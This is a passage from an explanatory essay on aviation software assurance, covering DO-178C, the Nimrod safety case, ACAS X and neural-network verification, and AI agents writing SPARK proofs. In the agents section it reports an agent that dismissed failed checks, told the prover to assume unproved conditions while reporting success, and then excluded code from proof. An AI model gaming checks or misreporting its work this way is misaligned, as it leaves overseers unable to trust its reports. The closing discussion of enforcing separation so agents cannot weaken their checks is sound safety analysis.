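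The reconstruction often lacks reasons why the required checks are enough. For level D, reviewers must show that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, trace to them, and are accurate and consistent. DO-178C does not explain why this is enough, so Holloway and Graydon could write only that it "is sufficient for Level D software". Level C adds three more checks on the same requirements, including whether they are verifiable, and level B adds another. The documents do not explain why level D does not need these additional checks.

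The reasons are missing partly because the committee could not agree on them, although its members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary. They disagreed even more about which objectives each level needed. Holloway and Graydon suggest that these disagreements may help explain why applicants find some assessors more demanding than others.

The gap matters to anyone who wants to replace a test with a proof. DO-333 could replace structural coverage only after identifying what coverage was for, such as exposing missing requirements. If an objective has no stated purpose, it is hard to tell whether a substitute does the same job.

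The reconstruction also revealed that no objective in DO-178C directly requires a team to show that its high-level or low-level requirements are complete. DO-333 does require this of a team that replaces coverage analysis with proof, at least in the limited sense that the requirements cover every input and output.

Holloway and Graydon found the main arguments generally adequate in the abstract, given a sound safety process, but could not judge most of the supporting arguments without the details of a real project. Rushby put it more bluntly in his slides, writing, "We don't really know why DO-178B worked". This makes it hard to predict what will happen when the software or the way people develop it changes.

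Regulators have since written down some reasons of their own in EASA and FAA's *Criteria for accepting alternative standards* (2023), which contains twenty criteria for judging standards from other industries, each with a rationale. A task force of regulators and industry representatives wrote the criteria by asking what each activity in the existing guidance achieves and why anyone should do it. They then tried the criteria on ISO 26262, a standard for car electronics. The agencies do not plan to use the criteria to certify individual products, according to EASA and FAA's *How to consider the Abstraction Layer within the current regulatory framework* (2024). The rationales help a reader understand the objectives, but they were written afterwards and do not measure what each objective contributes.

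### Three properties instead of a list

The FAA explored a more radical alternative at a workshop in December 2015, where invited experts tried to reduce the objectives for software, hardware and whole systems to a handful. By 2016 they had three, now called the Overarching Properties. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) reports that reactions at the first public presentation ranged from fury to eagerness to get started.

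The table paraphrases the properties and illustrates them with faults from the spoiler example.

| Property | What the applicant must show | A fault that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written description of the product's behaviour correctly and completely captures what people need from it | The requirement overlooks the flooded runway |
| Correctness | The product behaves as described, under all foreseeable operating conditions | The programmer types "exclusive-or" instead of "or" |
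| Innocuity | Anything in the product that the description does not call for has no unacceptable effect on safety | A leftover debugging line clears a brake warning |

Formal methods support some parts of this scheme better than others. A proof can give strong evidence of correctness, and data-flow analysis can find additions like the debugging line. Intent depends mostly on engineers, pilots and safety assessors understanding what the aircraft needs.

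The working group, which included Holloway, spent most of 2017 and 2018 trying to write criteria for deciding whether a product has the three properties. Case studies by a European research project exposed shortcomings in those criteria, so the group turned to written arguments instead. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) is a guide to writing and judging them. The applicant therefore has more freedom than under DO-178C, but the regulator has to assess an argument instead of checking agreed items.

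Holloway acknowledges that nobody has conclusively shown the three properties to be sufficient. Supporters have challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three properties and still should not fly, and by 2019 no one had done so. The lack of a counterexample is only limited support, because the properties are so broad. If such a product turned out to have a dangerous flaw, a defender could usually reply that the written description had failed to capture a need, so the product never had the property of intent. Showing that a particular product has the properties is harder than defending the claim that they are sufficient.

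Daw and Holloway list 14 case studies: six on conventional systems, three on development tools, and five involving machine learning. In one study, engineers wrote arguments for the same auxiliary power unit at levels A and D to see how the two should differ. Daw and Holloway conclude that projects are using the properties successfully, but they mention no aircraft product that a regulator has approved on this basis. In July 2026, the FAA-sponsored report *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues) still described the FAA and NASA as considering the properties as a foundation for an alternative to the existing guidance. The alternative would be for software that the guidance cannot handle, and applicants who prefer DO-178C could keep using it.

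### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review, which reported in October 2009.

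The Nimrod already had a safety case, which had taken nearly four years to produce, from 2001 to 2005, and had cost more than £400,000. The Review, quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. Most people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

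That belief could easily affect how an engineer examined a hazard. If the list included "fuel leaks onto a hot pipe", the engineer could write that this had never caused a fire in 30 years, or could inspect the aircraft to see whether a leak could reach the pipe. Either answer would complete the entry, but only the inspection could show that the belief was wrong. The record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who knew only that there had been no such fire in 30 years should expect just an even chance of another 30 years without one.

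Haddon-Cave told an Oil & Gas UK conference that outsourcing the safety case had produced a large amount of paper and a false conclusion that the aircraft was safe. The Review proposed replacing safety cases with "Risk Cases". According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, these were to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". The emphasis on home-grown work makes sense because the people who operate and maintain an aircraft are more likely to know where it leaks.

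The Nimrod is one example, and it received this scrutiny because the aircraft crashed. If a safety case leads someone to repair a pipe in time, there is no accident to investigate. The Review therefore shows that an expensive safety case can miss an obvious danger, but not how often this happens.

### Fallacies and misleading numbers

In 2006, William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues published a list of fallacies for reviewers to look for, based partly on a survey of real safety arguments. Their categories include circular reasoning and leaving out key evidence. For example, a team leaves out key evidence if it reports that Frama-C proved a function meets its contract but doesn't mention that the contract is too weak to rule out a dangerous result. Such lists can help reviewers, but a fallacy in the argument doesn't mean that the system is unsafe, because the conclusion may be true for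 reasons the writer didn't give.

Other researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves. Rushby (2017) points out that DO-178C accepts less assurance at lower software levels, and that it would be useful to measure how much is lost. Graydon and Holloway (2016) studied the proposed methods (12, by Rushby's count) in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They found that the inventors usually supported their methods with an example that gave a plausible answer, rather than an experiment or a study of past projects. Graydon and Holloway also constructed cases in which the methods gave implausible answers.

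A simple invented method shows how this can happen. Suppose an argument needs ten claims to be true, and the method averages the confidence in each. Nine claims have 99 percent confidence. Nobody has checked the tenth, that fuel can't reach a hot pipe, so it gets zero. The average is

(9 × 0.99 + 0) / 10 = 0.891

The argument has no support for a claim it needs, yet its score of 89 percent looks reassuring. Adding more well-supported claims would raise the score further.

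Robin Bloomfield of the safety consultancy Adelard and John Rushby have since proposed a method that uses only elementary probability, and argue that Graydon and Holloway's examples do not defeat it. One of its tools adds up the doubts. If *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the probabilities that each of *n* necessary claims is false, then

P(all the claims are true) ≥ 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ)

This holds whether or not the claims are independent. For the fuel-pipe argument, the unchecked claim has a doubt of 100 percent, so the guaranteed confidence is zero, as it should be. For the `clamp` argument, a doubt of 1 percent about each of its six claims leaves at least 94 percent confidence. But for an argument with 71 necessary claims, as many as DO-178C has objectives for level A, the same doubt about each claim would guarantee only 29 percent.

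The formula prevents one kind of mistake, but someone still has to estimate the doubts that go into it, and an engineer who already believes the aircraft is safe will give small estimates.

### Assurance 2.0 and the search for defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby's broader answer to these criticisms is Assurance 2.0, which requires developers to understand almost completely how a system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. Developers must also look for defeaters. They should stop only when they are confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision to use the system.

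For instance, a reviewer of the `clamp` argument might write, "After a sensor failure, the program could pass `clamp` its limits in the wrong order." The developers must investigate this claim. If Astrée proves that min ≤ max for every reading the failed sensor could send, they have refuted the defeater and keep the refutation in the case. If they find that the analysis covered only working sensors, the defeater remains unresolved until they extend the analysis or change the design.

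Assurance 2.0 also separates what a tool reports from what the developers conclude from it. One way to judge the evidence is to ask how much likelier it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that the code for `clamp` is right, and that correct code always passes the proof. With the weak contract, half of all faulty versions might pass too. A successful proof then raises the assessor's confidence to

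0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 95 percent

With the complete contract, a faulty version would pass only through a flaw in the tool. If the chance of that is one in a thousand, confidence rises to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.001) ≈ 99.99 percent

The numbers are invented, but they show why "Frama-C proved it" is incomplete as evidence. The tool reports a successful proof in both cases.

A serious search for defeaters might have helped the Nimrod engineers. "Fuel could reach the hot pipe" is an obvious defeater for the claim that fire is unlikely, and a clean record would not have been enough to refute it. But somebody who knew the aircraft would have had to raise it, and managers would have had to pay for the inspection. A team that wants to finish quickly can list only the defeaters it knows how to dismiss. Nobody can show that the list is complete, for the same reason that nobody can show that the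 requirements are complete. Independent reviewers make omissions less likely, especially if their success depends on finding faults.

### Separating the method from the people who use it

There is very little evidence that either following DO-178C or writing an assurance case produces safety by itself. DO-178C has the better-documented record, but nobody has separated its effect from the other possible explanations for that record. Assurance cases have a long history in other industries, but those industries' accident rates can't be compared directly with aviation's because the hazards and technology are so different. No published trial has given similar teams the same system and had some follow a list of objectives while others wrote an argument.

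Both approaches also depend on competent people. The Overarching Properties include an explicit assumption that the people who define a product's behaviour know enough to do so. Holloway defends this assumption on the grounds that aviation has long inferred competence from successful compliance with the guidance. In the Nimrod case, Haddon-Cave blamed failures of leadership, culture and priorities during a period of reorganisation and budget cuts, and the same organisation could probably have completed a checklist just as badly.

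Researchers could at least test whether the format of the evidence helps reviewers find mistakes. They could take a design with a known fault, such as the shared counter in the CerTA FCS sensor logic, and give one group of reviewers an assurance case and another the usual compliance records, with the same time to study them. If many more reviewers found the fault in one format, that would be useful evidence, obtained without waiting for an accident. The researchers would need several designs, because one fault might happen to be easier to see in a diagram of claims than in a table of test results.

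Until someone does this, the strongest reason to write an assurance case is practical. A team that replaces unit tests with proof loses several things the tests did incidentally, such as checking the compiler and exposing hardware defects. The team could meet an objective about low-level requirements without noticing those losses, but an engineer who had to explain why the proof was an adequate substitute would be more likely to notice them.

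## Neural networks on aircraft and AI-written flight code

A neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and repeats this over several layers. A training program, rather than an engineer, sets the weights by adjusting them until the outputs come close to the desired answers on a large set of examples. This makes it hard to apply DO-178C, under which every piece of a program should trace to a requirement, because individual weights don't trace to any.

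### Why DO-178C does not fit a trained network

With conventional software, engineers can trace a failure to a sentence in the requirements and correct it. Zrelli, Misson and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*, did this while developing collision-avoidance software for drones to level B. They modelled the high-level requirements in Alloy, a tool that searches small cases for violations. Alloy found a case in which the software detected a threat but did not order a manoeuvre. One requirement did not specify when to start a manoeuvre, and another did not specify which threat to deal with first. The team rewrote both, and Alloy found no further violations.

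If a neural network failed to order a manoeuvre, engineers would have no such sentence to correct. Suppose one of the network's weights is 0.37. A low-level requirement to "multiply the third input by 0.37" would only repeat the program, and no reviewer could judge whether 0.37 was the right number. The engineers could add examples of the failure to the training data and retrain the network, but this might change every weight and make some previously correct advice wrong.

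Structural coverage is no help either. The code for one layer can be as short as this:

```c
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    sum = bias[i];
    for (j = 0; j < m; j++)
        sum = sum + weight[i][j] * input[j];
    output[i] = (sum > 0) ? sum : 0;
}
```

A single test executes every statement. A few tests make `sum > 0` both true and false, which is enough for full MC/DC. If someone replaced the trained weights with random ones, the network would be useless, but the same code could still reach 100 percent coverage.

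Unit proof could show that this code multiplies and adds correctly, but the data determine the behaviour that matters for safety. The same difficulty arises with any program that bases its decisions on a large table of numbers.

### A proof about the collision-avoidance tables

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The FAA led development of its successor, ACAS X. The designers estimated how likely aircraft are to climb, descend or turn, and a computer calculated a score for each possible advisory in a huge number of situations. In flight, the system looks up the scores, estimates scores for situations between the listed ones, and usually issues the advisory with the best score.

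Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) write in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that testing every path through such a program is "hopelessly insufficient", because most of its decisions come from the table. They worked with the ACAS X developers to look for advisories that could lead to a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They proved a general condition under which an advisory is safe, then checked the table against it.

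Their model of an encounter is a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with sudden events such as a new advisory. The motion follows three equations:

*r*′ = −*s*,  *h*′ = −*v*,  *v*′ = *a*

Here *r* is the horizontal distance to the other aircraft, *s* is the speed at which *r* shrinks, *h* is the other aircraft's height above one's own, *v* is one's own vertical speed relative to the other aircraft, and *a* is the vertical acceleration. Using the theorem prover KeYmaera, the researchers proved that if an advisory meets their condition and the pilot follows it, then |*r*| > 500 or |*h*| > 100 at every later moment. The proof covers all positions and speeds. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a way to derive such conditions automatically, reports that the proof took hundreds of hours of human work.

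The table had about 649 billion entries to check. In 15.2 billion of them, or 2.3 percent, the advisory failed the condition although another one would have met it. The remaining 97.7 percent include cases where no available advisory met the condition, so that figure does not measure safety.

In one of the counterexamples, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 50 feet per second. Another aircraft, 1,200 feet higher and 4,000 feet away, is descending at the same rate, and the horizontal gap is closing at 180 feet per second. The two will meet horizontally after about 22 seconds, by which time the other aircraft will have descended 1,111 feet. If the pilot keeps climbing, it will pass more than 1,000 feet below. But the table's advice was "do not climb". A pilot who obeys rises only another 155 feet while levelling off, and the height difference becomes

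1,200 − 1,111 − 155 = −66 feet

The other aircraft passes 66 feet below, which is a near collision. The developers found that the table's estimates of horizontal timing were inaccurate and began to improve that part of the system.

Many of the other counterexamples were less serious. The proof assumed the pilot would follow the first advisory forever, but ACAS X can issue a better one a second later. When the researchers allowed for a follow-up advisory, the number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and how sharply they assumed pilots would respond.

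The comparison covered only the listed situations. Between them, the system can choose an advisory that is not the best at any of the surrounding points. The model also assumed perfect sensors and two aircraft that never turn. So although the work found real faults in ACAS X, it did not prove the whole system safe. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes another assumption by letting the other aircraft act independently, even in ways that make a collision more likely.

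The safety condition does not depend on any version of the table. Jeannin and colleagues suggest that the aircraft could check each advisory against this condition in flight and replace those that fail. Such a monitor would work just as well if a neural network produced the advisories.

### Six hundred million numbers in 2.4 megabytes

ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Its horizontal logic has five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The table lists a score for each advisory in 120 million situations, or 600 million numbers. Even after the designers had shrunk it by a factor of 180, it took up more than 2 gigabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen wanted to get it below about 120 megabytes so that it would fit on the computers aircraft already carry, because certifying new hardware would have been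 slow and expensive (*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2018).

The researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the scores. Small errors mattered because the best two advisories often have similar scores. If the scores are 10.0 and 9.9, an error of 0.2 can reverse their order. They therefore changed the training to penalise such errors more heavily, which raised the share of turning advisories that matched the table from 72–74 percent to 90–94 percent. The finished networks needed only 2.4 megabytes.

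A prototype of ACAS Xu used 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft reach the same height. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 units, and five outputs. This gives about 13,300 weights and other constants per network, or roughly 600,000 in total, a thousandth as many numbers as the table contains.

The table describes in detail what the ACAS Xu networks should do, and most neural networks have no such description. But the networks differed from the table on 6 to 10 percent of turning advisories. In millions of simulated encounters, they performed better than the table on most measures and slightly worse on one. An assessor could not count every difference as a fault, because some may have been improvements.

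### How Reluplex splits a network into cases

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved properties of these networks directly. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and then applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0:

ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*)

A unit is active if it passes its number on and inactive if it outputs 0. Once we know which units are active, the whole network reduces to multiplication by constants and addition, which standard algorithms handle well.

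Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input, *x*, and two hidden units. The first unit calculates ReLU(*x*), the second calculates ReLU(−*x*), and the output is the first minus the second. A tool can prove that the output always equals the input by checking four cases.

| First unit | Second unit | Possible when | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | *x* ≥ 0 | *x* − 0 = *x* |
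| Inactive | Active | *x* ≤ 0 | 0 − (−*x*) = *x* |
| Active | Active | *x* = 0 | 0 |
| Inactive | Inactive | *x* = 0 | 0 |

The output equals *x* in every case, so the proof is complete. A range analysis that treated the two units separately would fail here because it would not account for both units depending on the same *x*. For *x* between −1 and 1, it would calculate only that each unit's output is between 0 and 1.

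Two units give 2² = 4 cases, and 300 units give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. No computer could check them all, so Reluplex puts off splitting units into cases for as long as it can. It looks for a counterexample by guessing a value for every variable and then repairing the guesses that break a rule.

Suppose we ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex might start with every value at 0. The output is too small, so Reluplex raises the first unit's output to 0.5. This breaks the ReLU rule, because that unit's incoming value is still 0. Reluplex then raises the incoming value to 0.5 as well, which makes *x* equal to 0.5 and leaves the second unit at 0. All the rules now hold, so the answer is yes, and Reluplex didn't have to split any ReLU into cases.

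Reluplex splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only when repairs are not enough. It can also skip units that are always active or always inactive over the range being checked. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that the number of cases still grows exponentially in the worst case. In practice, though, Reluplex handled much larger networks than earlier specialised tools, which had managed a single hidden layer with 10 to 20 units.

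Katz and colleagues proved that the ACAS Xu networks always advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never do so if that aircraft is close and on a collision course. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs would not change the advisory.

These proofs cover every input in the stated range, including those that millions of simulations might miss. But they leave out most of the difficult decisions, such as whether to turn left or right at a moderate distance. Each proof also concerns one advisory at one moment, while avoiding a collision usually takes several advisories. The ACAS X proof covers the aircraft's movement over time, so a convincing argument for a network would need both kinds of proof. An applicant would also have to justify Reluplex's arithmetic, because the tool uses floating-point numbers and a rounding error could in principle make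 a result wrong.

### What verifiers can handle now

The 45 ACAS Xu networks from 2017 are still a standard test. *MUC-G4* (2025) uses them to evaluate a method for rechecking networks after compression, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, which are widely used for images. Some questions are still hard to answer even for networks this small. Levy and Perl describe an exact method for calculating how often small random changes to an input would alter a network's answer. It took hours on the ACAS Xu networks and timed out after 24 hours on slightly larger ones.

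Other tools have proved properties of much larger networks, including image classifiers with millions of weights in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers. Most of these properties concern robustness around a single image, for example that no small change in brightness changes its label from "runway" to "road". Over such a small range of inputs, most units stay active or stay inactive, so the tool has few cases to check. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how hard a proof will be.

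Robustness is also a weak property, because a robust network can still mistake a road for a runway. To prove that a network recognises every runway, an engineer would need a formula that distinguishes runways from everything else by their pixel values, and nobody has one. ACAS Xu is easier to specify because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, which engineers can use directly in a property.

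In a 2023 study, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, EASA and Collins Aerospace looked for useful properties of another network, which estimates the remaining life of a mechanical part from sensor data. One property was stability, meaning that a little sensor noise should change the estimate only a little. Another was monotonicity, meaning that signs of greater damage should never lead to a longer estimated life. An engineer can state both properties without knowing the correct estimate for any particular part, but a network that always predicted 1,000 hours would satisfy them.

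### What regulators want in place of low-level requirements

EASA has developed an approach called "learning assurance" in a series of guidance papers on machine learning. The developer describes the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the training data represent them, and keeps separate data for testing the finished network. The developer must also show that the version on the aircraft behaves like the trained network. Much of the evidence that would come from low-level requirements under DO-178C therefore has to come from the data.

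This gives reviewers something to examine. For a network that finds runways, they could ask whether the images include snow, low sun and worn markings. But the old difficulty remains that if nobody thought of flooded runways, they may be missing from the description of the operating conditions, the training data and the tests.

In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, and it planned a second proposal to apply them to particular areas of aviation. SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write a common standard, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The committee's first target was systems that finish learning before they enter service. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA also separates these from systems that keep learning in flight, and favours starting with low-risk uses. The roadmap does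 not give applicants an approved way to certify a network, though the Overarching Properties may eventually provide one.

A network that has stopped learning is fixed, so engineers can test it, prove properties of it and run a monitor alongside it. If it kept learning in flight, each update could invalidate the evidence collected for the previous version.

### A language model translates the requirements

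AI can also help write conventional flight software, which leaves the usual chain of requirements and code in place. In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, Wang, Farrell and colleagues at the University of Manchester (2025) tested whether a language model could translate English requirements into formal properties, as Miller's team at Rockwell Collins had done by hand. Their system, SpecVerify, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a requirement and the corresponding C code. Claude wrote the property, and the model checker ESBMC tried to prove or refute it. The researchers used nine small aerospace designs from Lockheed Martin, with 58 requirements in total.

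SpecVerify reached a definite result for 27 of the 58 requirements, or 46.5 percent. NASA's CoCoSim tool, which used properties prepared by people, also reached one for 27. The score is low mostly because the model checker often ran out of time. Claude produced a property for every requirement, and 46 of the 58 were logically equivalent to those people had written.

Thirteen of the 27 results came from one design, an autopilot's mode logic, which the study lists as a training case. Without it, both tools reached 14 out of 45, or 31 percent. Neither tool got a result for any of the four requirements on a small neural network or any of the five on an effector blender. Rockwell Collins' model checker had also failed on the arithmetic in this kind of component.

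SpecVerify found an error that CoCoSim had missed. A routine was meant to return the middle of three readings by choosing the one closest to their average. If the readings are 10²⁴, 2 and 0, the average is about 3 × 10²³. In exact arithmetic, 2 is slightly closer to it than 0 is. On a real computer, both distances round to the same number, so the routine may return 0. CoCoSim used exact arithmetic, so it did not detect the problem. The error is real, but limiting the readings to values a sensor can produce might rule it out.

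In another case, the people preparing properties for CoCoSim had assumed that the aircraft's weight was greater than zero, although the requirements did not say so. The language model did not add this assumption. Leaving it out could cause a false alarm, but it also reveals the assumption, so someone can decide whether it belongs in the requirements.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not hold for larger programs, since the designs had only 41 to 251 lines of C code each. The study used a language model from 2024, so it is a poor guide to what current models can do. However, a better translator would not by itself stop the model checker from running out of time.

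### Agents that write code and prove it

In 2026 AI agents began to write both the program and the proof. AdaCore tried this on a program that manages drone sensors and is part of a US Air Force research platform. AdaCore's *Challenging Agentic AI with SPARK using OpenUxAS* (2026) describes how an agent translated the program from C++ into SPARK, about a thousand lines. The agent also wrote tests that covered 98 percent of the C++ code and used them to check that the two versions behaved the same way.

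The agent then had to prove that the SPARK program was free of runtime errors. It failed, and dismissed the failed checks as unimportant in notes throughout the code. An AdaCore engineer spent a couple of weeks, part-time, helping it split up long functions and give each number a realistic range. Some checks still failed because of a mistake in the original program, which could calculate a negative width for the area a sensor covers on the ground. The agent had copied the mistake, and tests that compared the two versions could not expose it because both gave the same wrong answer.

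The engineer recorded these lessons in an instruction file, and with a first draft of that file the agent completed the proof by itself. This account covers one small program and comes from AdaCore, which sells SPARK. Still, the account describes the first failure in detail, and the negative width is good evidence that the proof found something the tests had missed.

The largest of these projects was in security software. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, reports that agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote encryption routines and network protocols in SPARK. The human supervisor wrote none of the agents' code or proofs. The collection came to 77,700 lines, and the SPARK tools proved all 49,280 logical conditions they generated. About 5,000 of those conditions belonged to a component that a person had written.

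For most of the collection, the proofs showed only that there were no runtime errors. Philipp also had proofs that some components, including the AES encryption routines, calculated the right results, but no proof that any of the network protocols was correct or secure.

For one encryption scheme, a junior developer had needed about six weeks to write and prove a comparable program. The agent needed roughly six hours of supervision:

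6 weeks × 40 hours ÷ 6 hours = 40

Philipp estimates the saving at 20 to 40 times, after allowing for review and the time spent preparing instructions. This estimate is based on one comparison with one developer. It excludes the work an aircraft maker would have to do to certify the program, and some of the protocol software was only a prototype.

Agents can also maintain old proofs. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes a proof of some memory operations that the latest version of the prover could no longer complete. Ochem, AdaCore's chief product officer, had written the proof seven years earlier and expected the repair to take several days, but an agent finished it in about an hour. This is encouraging for aircraft software, which manufacturers maintain for decades. However, the program had not changed, and repairing a proof after the requirements change could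 be much harder.

AdaCore is building products around this work. On 3 November 2026 it announced a collaboration with Carnegie Mellon University researchers on Verus, a proof tool for the Rust language, but the announcement included no results (Barker, 2026, *AdaCore and CMU Researchers Announce Collaboration around Formal Verification of Rust*). Later that month, AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* presented GNAT Foundry, which combines AI-written code with SPARK proof and requirements tracing.

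### What stays difficult when proof is cheap

In Philipp's project, several programs passed every proof and were still wrong. One agent had to combine four pieces of data in a fixed order to create a session key for SSH, a protocol for secure connections, but it swapped two of them. The proof succeeded because nobody had specified the order, and the connection appeared to start normally. The mistake became apparent only when the program exchanged its first encrypted message with OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation.

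In another program, the agent always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of that encryption scheme. Published test data for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

Both checks worked because other people had already written down or programmed the right answer. Cryptography has an unusual number of such standards and programs. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how engineers turn a published standard into a formal specification and use AI agents to help prove that Rust code meets it. In a similar project, agents wrote and proved encryption software without human guidance, but they started from specifications by the US National Security Agency (*AdaCore's Content by M. Anthony Aiello*). An aircraft maker has no published standard for its spoiler logic and no independent program to test it against.

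Agents also take shortcuts. When Philipp's agent could not prove some conditions, it inserted commands telling the prover to assume them, and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent excluded parts of the code from the proof. Banning exclusions would not have worked because some code, such as network communication, has to stay outside the proof, so a human reviewer had to decide which exclusions were legitimate.

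DO-178C's rule on independence addresses part of this problem. If the same agent writes the contract, the code and the tests, it can repeat one misunderstanding in all three. A second agent may not help much if it runs on the same model. A person who compares the contract with the requirement before looking at the code provides a more independent check.

For code that the tools handle well, specification is therefore likely to become the main difficulty. Floating-point control laws are still hard to prove, and even if proofs become easier to produce, engineers will still need to qualify compilers and test parts such as landing-gear switches. Easier proofs could also improve specifications. Airbus mostly proves low-level requirements, one function at a time. If agents did that work, its engineers could spend the time on properties of the whole system, such as how it behaves when one sensor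 fails, and show the resulting counterexamples to pilots.

### Whether aviation is a model for general AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes extending this kind of assurance to AI systems with much broader abilities. In this approach, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or another quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification. Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex, contributed to the paper.

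The ACAS X study has a world model (its equations of motion), a specification (the limits of 500 and 100 feet) and a verifier (KeYmaera). It is a good example of what the approach can achieve, but collision avoidance is unusually favourable because two distances are enough to define the danger.

Critics doubt that anyone can write the first two components for a general system. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that we have no models of the physical world detailed enough to extend those proofs to the harms people fear most. The specification is just as hard to write. An AI assistant's explanation of how bacteria multiply may help a nurse prevent an infection or help someone else cause one. Because the text is the same in both cases, no formula over the text can distinguish them, and a formula over the consequences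 would need a model of what every reader might do.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that world models and specifications will vary in quality, and do not require a perfect model before starting. Their programme is therefore reasonable for narrow uses, such as controlling a power grid or a chemical plant. For a general assistant, the objection still seems decisive, because a proof against a poor specification could make people overconfident.

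Levy and Perl propose a statistical certificate instead. A public authority would first set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs to which it applies. The developer would then use RoMA to estimate whether the system meets that limit. RoMA makes many small random changes to an input and records the system's confidence in its most likely wrong answer each time. It fits a normal distribution to these scores, transforming them first if necessary, and uses it to calculate how often the confidence would cross a danger threshold. RoMA does not need the system's weights, so it can be used on systems far too large for Reluplex.

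On networks the size of those in ACAS Xu, Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within 1 percent of the exact result in under 16 minutes. That is useful for common failures, but aviation's limits are far lower. Suppose the scores average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.5. The threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and a bell curve gives

P(score > 0.5) ≈ 10⁻⁹

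A thousand samples would probably contain no score more than about four standard deviations from the mean. The samples therefore could not confirm the figure of 10⁻⁹, which would come from the assumed shape of the curve. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always follow a normal distribution. Their certificate also excludes deliberate attacks, a serious omission for a public chatbot, since some users will search for inputs that make it fail.

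Safety cases require less mathematics. *Safety Cases*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024), describes several arguments a developer could make for an advanced AI system: that it is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent it from doing so, or that there is good evidence it will behave well even though it could do harm. The first argument weakens as systems become more capable, and the third depends on predicting behaviour in situations that nobody has tested. As the Nimrod case showed, a developer who already believes the system is safe can write a long safety case without finding the danger.

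Safeguards are the part that most resembles aviation, because engineers can often specify them exactly. One example is that an agent can't change the program that checks its proofs. This is a property of the computer around the model, so a verified kernel such as seL4 could enforce it whatever the model does. Philipp relied on written instructions and human review to keep agents from weakening their own checks. Enforced separation would be stronger, but it would still not stop an agent from doing harm through a connection it is allowed to use, such as an email account.
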